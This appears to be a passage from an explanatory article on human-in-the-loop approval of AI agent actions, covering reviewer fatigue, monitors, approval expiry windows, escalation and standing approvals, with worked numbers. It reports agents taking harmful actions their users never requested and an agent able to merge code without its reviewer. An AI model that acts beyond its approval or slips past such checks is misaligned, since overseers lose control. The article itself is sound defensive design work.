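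Better-informed decisions took longer. Reviewers with the log needed more than twice as long as those with the short description, and half of their decisions took longer than 38.6 seconds. They also rated the work as considerably more demanding. But more time doesn't by itself make a decision better, since reviewers with the combined consequence took about five seconds less than those with the log and approved no more unsafe requests.

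A short decision window might make approvers careless, or it might make them refuse whatever they have no time to read. No published experiment appears to have tested either effect on approvals of agent actions. Researchers have studied time pressure in related tasks. Stilwell (2022), in a student thesis, examined it in people judging whether text messages were scams. Someone who reads a suspicious text has no payment order or invoice to check it against, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about how Dana would respond.

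The evidence on repetition is better, though it comes mainly from Anthropic's one experiment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply and assumes that every prompt uses some of it. In this model, asking more often improves safety up to a point and then reduces it, because the reviewer becomes too tired to notice the request that matters. The result comes from the model alone, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with people.

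Anthropic's two detection rates allow a rough calculation of what a designer could gain by asking less. Suppose that a system which asks about everything buries the dangerous request behind 50 others, where the reviewer catches 5 percent. A selective system keeps the reviewer fresh, and she catches 17 percent of what she sees. If s is the share of dangerous requests that the selective system shows her, it does better when

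0.17 × s > 0.05, so s > 29 percent

If the number of prompts caused the whole decline, the company would still be slightly better off with a filter that missed two thirds of the dangerous requests. Rest alone would help little, because even with a perfect filter, a fresh reviewer would miss 83 percent of the dangerous requests.

### What happens when the money is real

Anthropic's testers worked in a disposable environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned that a destructive command there could do no harm, while an engineer who sees a command that would delete her company's customer records may well look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive, and they did not have other work waiting, as Dana did. Nobody knows whether these differences made them more or less careful overall than an engineer at work.

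The share of bad requests is just as artificial. In Hossain and colleagues' study, every second request broke the rules, so participants soon learned to expect violations, whereas Dana might see one fraudulent invoice in several years. The researchers expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary the proportion of bad requests.

For these reasons, the differences within an experiment are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. Anthropic's testers all worked under similar conditions, so the gap between early and late prompts is useful to a designer even if 17 and 5 percent are both wrong for an accounts department. The results don't show that Dana has a 13.6 percent chance of stopping a bad payment.

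Anthropic studied real work rather than an artificial setting, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a language model graded the harm.

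### Fewer prompts or automated review

One response to this evidence is to keep people in charge but ask them less often, with better questions. Wang and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that only the user knows what she intended. A model that judges actions has to infer her intention from instructions that may be vague, and an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the judge in the same way. Two findings support this view. The volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more facts, and the users reject 39 percent of plans.

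The other response is to have software review every action and ask a person only about the rare case it can't settle. Wang and colleagues found no production system in April 2026 that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. By August, Anthropic was making a check of this general kind the default on several plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

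Hossain and colleagues' monitor, the program that supplied the facts for their screens, gives an idea of how few cases might be left for people. It examined 240 proposed actions, half of which broke the rules:

| | Flagged as a violation | Passed as allowed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 violations | 107 | 7 | 6 |
| 120 legitimate actions | 5 | 113 | 2 |

If only the undecided cases went to a reviewer, she would see eight requests instead of 240, but she would never see the seven violations that the monitor passed. The number of undecided cases depends on how complete the records of the agent's actions are. When some records were missing and the system blocked every undecided case, the agent finished only 76.7 percent of its legitimate tasks, so a reviewer would have had far more cases to review.

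The experiments don't settle which response is better, because none compared a reviewer who sees a few well-explained requests with software working alone. They do suggest how to divide the work between people and software. People are poor at comparing digits and at staying alert through a long series of routine prompts, while software can compare digits accurately however many prompts there are. Dana's company can have software check the account number against its supplier register and block any mismatch before a prompt reaches her. Dana then only has to judge whether the company received the goods and owes the money, which a classifier can't work out from the payment order.

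The company can also measure how well she answers that question. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors among real requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. The executor must refuse these test payments whatever Dana replies. If she caught all 20 of 20, her true detection rate would probably be above 86 percent, because someone with a lower rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

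0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049

Twenty planted errors over a year would show how she performs at her own desk, with her usual interruptions, and give her a reason to expect that the next invoice might be wrong. The same paper advises against letting anyone who benefits from an approval give it. In Dana's company, that rules out the manager who ordered the goods and wants the supplier paid before the weekend.

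## How long an approval should stay valid, worked through with numbers

If the time limit on an approval is too short, Dana's honest answers arrive late and the system has to ask again. If it is too long, someone can use the approval after the invoice has changed, or after stealing the token. A small model gives a rough estimate of the size of both problems.

### A model with two assumptions

The first assumption is about people. Suppose response times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 10 minutes and a spread (sigma) of 1.5. Half of all answers then come within 10 minutes, about two thirds take between 2 and 45 minutes, and a few take many hours. The share that arrives within W minutes is

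F(W) = Φ(ln(W / 10) / 1.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second assumption is that the facts behind an approval change at random, on average once a day. As a day has 1,440 minutes, the chance of at least one change within W minutes is

C(W) = 1 − e^(−W / 1440)

When a request expires, the system sends a new one. How many it sends depends on why nobody answered. If each prompt has an independent chance F(W) of being answered before it expires, the system sends 1 / F(W) prompts on average. But if Dana is in a meeting, another prompt won't make her answer sooner. Suppose she looks at her phone once, T minutes after the first prompt, whatever the system does. By then it has sent T / W prompts, rounded up.

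| Window | Answered in time | Prompts, if retries are independent | Prompts, if she looks once | Facts change within the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 32% | 3.1 | 6.7 | 0.3% |
| 15 minutes | 61% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1% |
| 60 minutes | 88% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4% |
| 24 hours | over 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 63% |

With a five-minute window, two thirds of honest answers come too late. Dana's would have missed the deadline by about a minute and a half.

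### Measured times in place of the assumed ones

The model can use measured response times for phone notifications in general in place of the missing ones for agent approvals. For *Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time* (2022), Heinisch, Gao and colleagues followed 18 university staff for five weeks in early 2020 and measured how long each took to open the app behind a notification. The figures below cover 40,290 notifications.

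| Window | Assumed share | Measured share | Prompts, from the measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 32% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 15 minutes | 61% | about 64% (interpolated) | 1.6 |
| 60 minutes | 88% | 76% | 1.3 |
| 24 hours | over 99% | 94% | 1.1 |

The prompt counts again depend on the assumption that retries are independent. The 15-minute figure comes from a log-normal curve (median 3.2 minutes, sigma 4.2) through the measured values for five minutes and one hour. The curve predicts 93 percent for a full day, close to the measured value.

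People opened notifications faster than the model predicts at first, but the slowest responses took much longer than predicted. After a day, 6 percent of the notifications were still unopened, compared with about 0.05 percent in the model. Most of the notifications came from messaging apps, and opening an app takes less thought than approving a payment, so the short-window figures are probably too optimistic for Dana.

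The average also hides large differences between people. One participant responded to 49 percent of notifications within five minutes, and another to only 18 percent. The first would need 2.0 prompts per request and the second 5.4, so a team made up equally of the two would need 3.7. Using their average share instead gives 2.9, which is too low.

The right window also depends on the channel. *NotiMind* (2017) cites a 2014 study in which the median response time at weekends was 3.5 minutes for messengers and 27.7 minutes for email. If sigma is 1.5 for both, a five-minute window catches 59 percent of the messenger answers and 13 percent of the email answers. According to *Email Notifications with CIBA*, by the login software company Auth0, a request that lasts up to 300 seconds goes out as a push notification, and one that lasts from 301 seconds to 72 hours goes out by email. The longer window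 suits email's slower response times, but Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* recommends push because email is more vulnerable to phishing. A customer who wants a window longer than five minutes has to accept that added risk.

The once-a-day rate of change is even less certain than the response times. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examined automated approvals in five test environments for software that adjusts itself. After the same delay, between 5.3 and 48.4 percent of the verdicts had changed, depending on the environment. These were a machine's verdicts, but the ninefold range suggests that different kinds of action need different expiry times. If the facts change once a month on average, the chance of a change within 24 hours is 3 percent, but if they change once an hour, the chance is 8 percent within five minutes.

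*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency, edit rate and rejection rate among the evidence that human approval is working. A company that puts its own latency data into the model should include requests that expired unanswered. If it leaves them out and its window is five minutes, every response time in the data will be five minutes or less, even if some approvers needed longer.

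### What a repeated prompt costs

Repeat prompts also create more chances for a mistake. If someone mistakenly approves a wrong request with probability p each time she answers it, the chance of at least one mistaken yes in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an approver has a 5 percent chance of approving a wrong request each time she answers a prompt, three prompts give a 1 − 0.95³ = 14 percent chance that she approves it. A prompt that expires on a locked phone doesn't count, because it can't produce a yes. A refusal should therefore close the request permanently. If the agent can ask again, a single lapse of attention across many prompts is enough for a wrong request to be approved.

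As with repeated login prompts, p may not stay constant. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers for whom each prompt made the next approval more likely. In a separate simulation, limiting the number of prompts roughly halved the success of repeated requests. Auth0 sends a user at most five requests a minute, which still allows 300 an hour. Allowing only one open request per action would be much stricter and would rarely inconvenience anyone.

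*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that excessive requests also lead to broad "remember my approval" permissions, so a very short window may result in an approval with no limit.

### A day to decide and seconds to execute

In the opinion column *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky argues that permission for one narrow action for five minutes is easier to audit than permission that follows the user all afternoon. In his example, an employee approves an order for machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. A five-minute limit alone would not stop the changed order, because the approval would still have three minutes left. Tsipursky's other rule would stop it, because a material change invalidates the approval and requires a new decision.

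The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lets an expense request wait up to seven days for approval. A long wait is useful because managers travel and fall ill, and a request that expires before they return only has to start again. However, the code validates the expense before the wait and doesn't validate it again before processing it. If the relevant facts change once a day on average, the chance that nothing has changed after seven days is 0.1 percent.

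Tsipursky writes about the time after an approval and Cloudflare about the time before it, so both can be right: a system can have a long decision window and a short use window. Dana could have a day to answer, while the executor has ten seconds to act on her answer and must recheck the facts first. Santos-Grueiro found in tests of short-lived reservations that seconds are enough for the machines, and clock errors add little. The chance that the facts change during those ten seconds is about 0.01 percent.

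A day-long decision window also carries less risk than the 63 percent in the first table, which applies to an approval used at the end of the day. If the executor acts as soon as Dana answers, only her response time matters, and most answers come early. Averaged over answers that arrive within 24 hours, the chance that the facts changed while the request was waiting is about 2 percent. The recheck catches those cases, provided it covers the fact that changed. Even if each of those cases needs a new prompt, the system sends about 1.02 prompts per completed request, compared with at least 3.1 for the five-minute window.

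The longer window also doesn't leave many more requests open. On average, a request with a 24-hour limit is open for 30 minutes. With a five-minute limit and independent retries, the prompts for one request are open for a total of 13 minutes. Making the limit 288 times longer therefore only slightly more than doubles the time a request is open.

Auth0's sample reverses the two windows. The user has 300 seconds to answer by default, and the access token in the sample response then lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day. Under the model, 68 percent of answers would arrive too late, and the facts would probably change before an approval expired. If the two numbers were swapped, fewer than one answer in 1,000 would be late, and the chance of a change between answer and use would be 0.3 percent.

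*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, includes the recheck in the approval process. A person's approval updates the recorded state, and the system then evaluates the action again under the current policy before deciding whether to release it. The decision window can be long in such a design because the approval is only one input to the final check.

With a long decision window, someone who holds back Dana's answer can still deliver it up to a day late. The delay hardly matters for an invoice, but choosing when a share purchase goes through could be worth a lot of money, so the decision window for shares should be minutes, or the approval should include a maximum price. Neither window stops a live relay, because the attacker passes the messages on without delay.

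### When the request changes or expires

The approval service can also check for changes to the invoice while it waits for approval. If the supplier sends a corrected invoice for 4,350 euros at 09:04, the service should close the first request and open a second one with a new challenge, showing the old and new amounts together. It should not replace the amount on an open screen, because Dana may tap just as it changes. With a separate challenge for each version, a tap on the old screen fails.

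If the facts change faster than people answer, the system can keep asking for approval indefinitely. With the assumed response times and one change an hour, about a quarter of requests would be out of date before anyone answered. A designer should then make the approval depend on fewer facts, because a shorter window would only add prompts.

Every request also needs an expiry time. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested harnesses, the programs that run a model's tools and ask for approval, and found that four of five let approval requests wait indefinitely. He also argues that stopping an agent should withdraw its open requests, so that a late answer has no effect. If Dana taps an expired request, the screen should show that no payment has gone out, because she might otherwise assume that the supplier has been paid.

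The safe default on expiry is to refuse the action, and silence should never count as approval. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a safe fallback when nobody responds, typically blocking the operation. If the action is still useful, the agent can prepare a new request from current facts, up to a fixed number of times.

If an approver doesn't respond, the system can also ask somebody else. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Under the assumed response times, the manager would almost never receive a request. On Heinisch and colleagues' figures, about 150 of every 1,000 requests would trigger a reminder and 60 would reach the manager. A company should know which figures are closer to its own before it tells managers that escalations will be rare.

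Escalation weakens security, because the second person usually knows less about the request. Someone who knows Dana's holiday dates could time a false invoice to reach her deputy. The company's policy should name the deputy in advance, so that the agent can't choose one, and the screen should show that Dana has not answered. The system must close the first request when it opens the second, because otherwise both people could approve and the company might pay twice.

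### Nights, weekends and emergencies

The model treats all hours alike, but approvers work only some of them. If requests arrive evenly over 24 hours and Dana answers only during her eight working hours, she answers about 11 percent of them within a five-minute window, a third of the 32 percent the model gives. The system would then need about nine prompts per completed request, most of them sent outside her working hours.

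It is better to count the decision window in the approver's working hours. A 24-hour limit on a request sent at 17:00 on Friday expires on Saturday, before she is back at work, while a limit of eight working hours would run until the end of Monday. The software should store the deadline in universal time and show it in her local time, because a request from a colleague in Singapore can reach her in Berlin at three in the morning.

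In an emergency, waiting may do more harm than acting. A company can prepare by having someone on call and approving a few limited, reversible actions in advance, such as pausing a faulty job or restoring the previous version of a program. Automatic approval after a timeout is a poor substitute, because anyone who could make a request look urgent and keep the approver from answering would get it approved.

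### Standing approvals and withdrawal

A standing approval lets an agent repeat a type of action without asking each time. Tsipursky accepts that some low-risk tasks need no new human decision. AWS would let agents read data on their own, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and require stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It recommends using fixed rules to decide the risk level, rather than a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent.

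AWS limits each standing approval to a particular command, resource or form of arguments, and rejects approvals that cover every future action of a given type. Reviewers must be able to audit and revoke these approvals, and high-risk actions either don't qualify or need regular reconfirmation. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that "always allow" saves effort but silently widens what the system trusts.

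Like a purchase mandate given in advance, a standing approval needs a budget as well as an expiry date. Suppose Dana lets the agent pay one known supplier up to 200 euros at a time, ten times a month, for three months. The most it can spend is

200 × 10 × 3 = 6,000 euros

The best experimental evidence on standing rules is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action separately. Another set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in this group.

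Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful. The conditions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from reducing the number of prompts.

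Software should also be cautious about turning repeated approvals into a standing one. A user who approves ten requests in a row may only be clicking through familiar prompts, as software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described doing. If that user accepts an automatic offer to "always allow", future requests will also go through without review.

Withdrawing an approval stops the next action if the executor checks with the approval service before each action, but someone has to withdraw it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a token can remain valid after its task is finished. The system should therefore cancel approvals when the task ends or the approver leaves the company, and keep the expiry date in case nobody remembers to cancel.

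### A payment, a deployment and an overnight batch

These settings are reasonable starting points, to be adjusted once a company has its own measurements.

| | Dana's payment | Code deployment | Overnight batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window | 8 working hours | 7 days | Until the batch starts |
| Use window | 10 seconds | Length of the tests plus a few minutes | Until a fixed time that night |
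| Recheck | Invoice open, account unchanged, approval not withdrawn | Same code, tests passed, no release freeze | Every payment separately |
| On expiry | Ask the deputy, then refuse | Close the request | Hold the payments until the next run |

A supplier usually allows weeks for payment, so a day's delay does Dana's company little harm. If she and her deputy both miss the request, the agent can prepare a new one while the invoice is still open. As with Santos-Grueiro's reservations, the ten seconds should start only when the executor is ready to pay, not while the payment waits in a queue.

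Code takes longer to approve. An agent that writes code usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the main version. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. For those with a final decision, the median time to that decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The means were much higher, at about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for each of the other two, because a minority of decisions took days or weeks. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge agents' pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026.

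The wait is longer at vLLM, an open-source project. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives a recent median of 1.04 days and a 90th percentile of 16.8 days for all the project's merged pull requests. A 24-hour decision window would cover about half of these requests. A log-normal curve through the two figures suggests that seven days would cover 81 percent. These times include rounds of revision, so a single decision on finished code should be faster.

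The main version often changes during such a wait. If it changes once an hour and the median answer takes two and a half hours, with the same sigma of 1.5, then for about 78 percent of requests it will change before anyone answers. An approval that required an unchanged main version would usually fail. The approval should instead cover the exact proposed change, and the system should combine that change with the current version and run the tests again. If the tests pass, the approval remains valid. If someone has to edit the change to make it fit, the reviewer should get a new request that shows the edits. The use window has to be long enough for the tests to run, and the system should check the approval one last time after they finish, immediately before deployment.

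*Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that the person who approved a merge on the code-sharing site GitHub used to hold the credential that carried it out. Now the agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can merge it without her. In the proposed design, a separate component compares the recorded approval with the pending action before committing anything.

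For an overnight batch, suppose Dana approves 200 payments at 17:30 and the bank run starts at 02:00. The use window can't be ten seconds, because 8.5 hours pass before the executor can act. If the facts behind each payment change independently, on average once in 30 days, the expected number of changed payments is

200 × 8.5 / 720 = 2.4

and the chance that at least one has changed is 91 percent. If any change cancelled the whole batch, it would fail nine nights out of ten. The executor should check each payment separately and leave out those whose facts have changed. To allow this, Dana's approval has to cover a list of 200 action digests instead of one digest for the whole file. The executor may remove payments from the list but must never add or alter one.

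Often the approval can happen closer to the payments. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found that seven involved human review with relaxed timing. Some agents processed requests hourly or overnight. If Dana's agent prepares the batch during the night and she approves it at 08:30, the bank can receive the payments a few seconds later.
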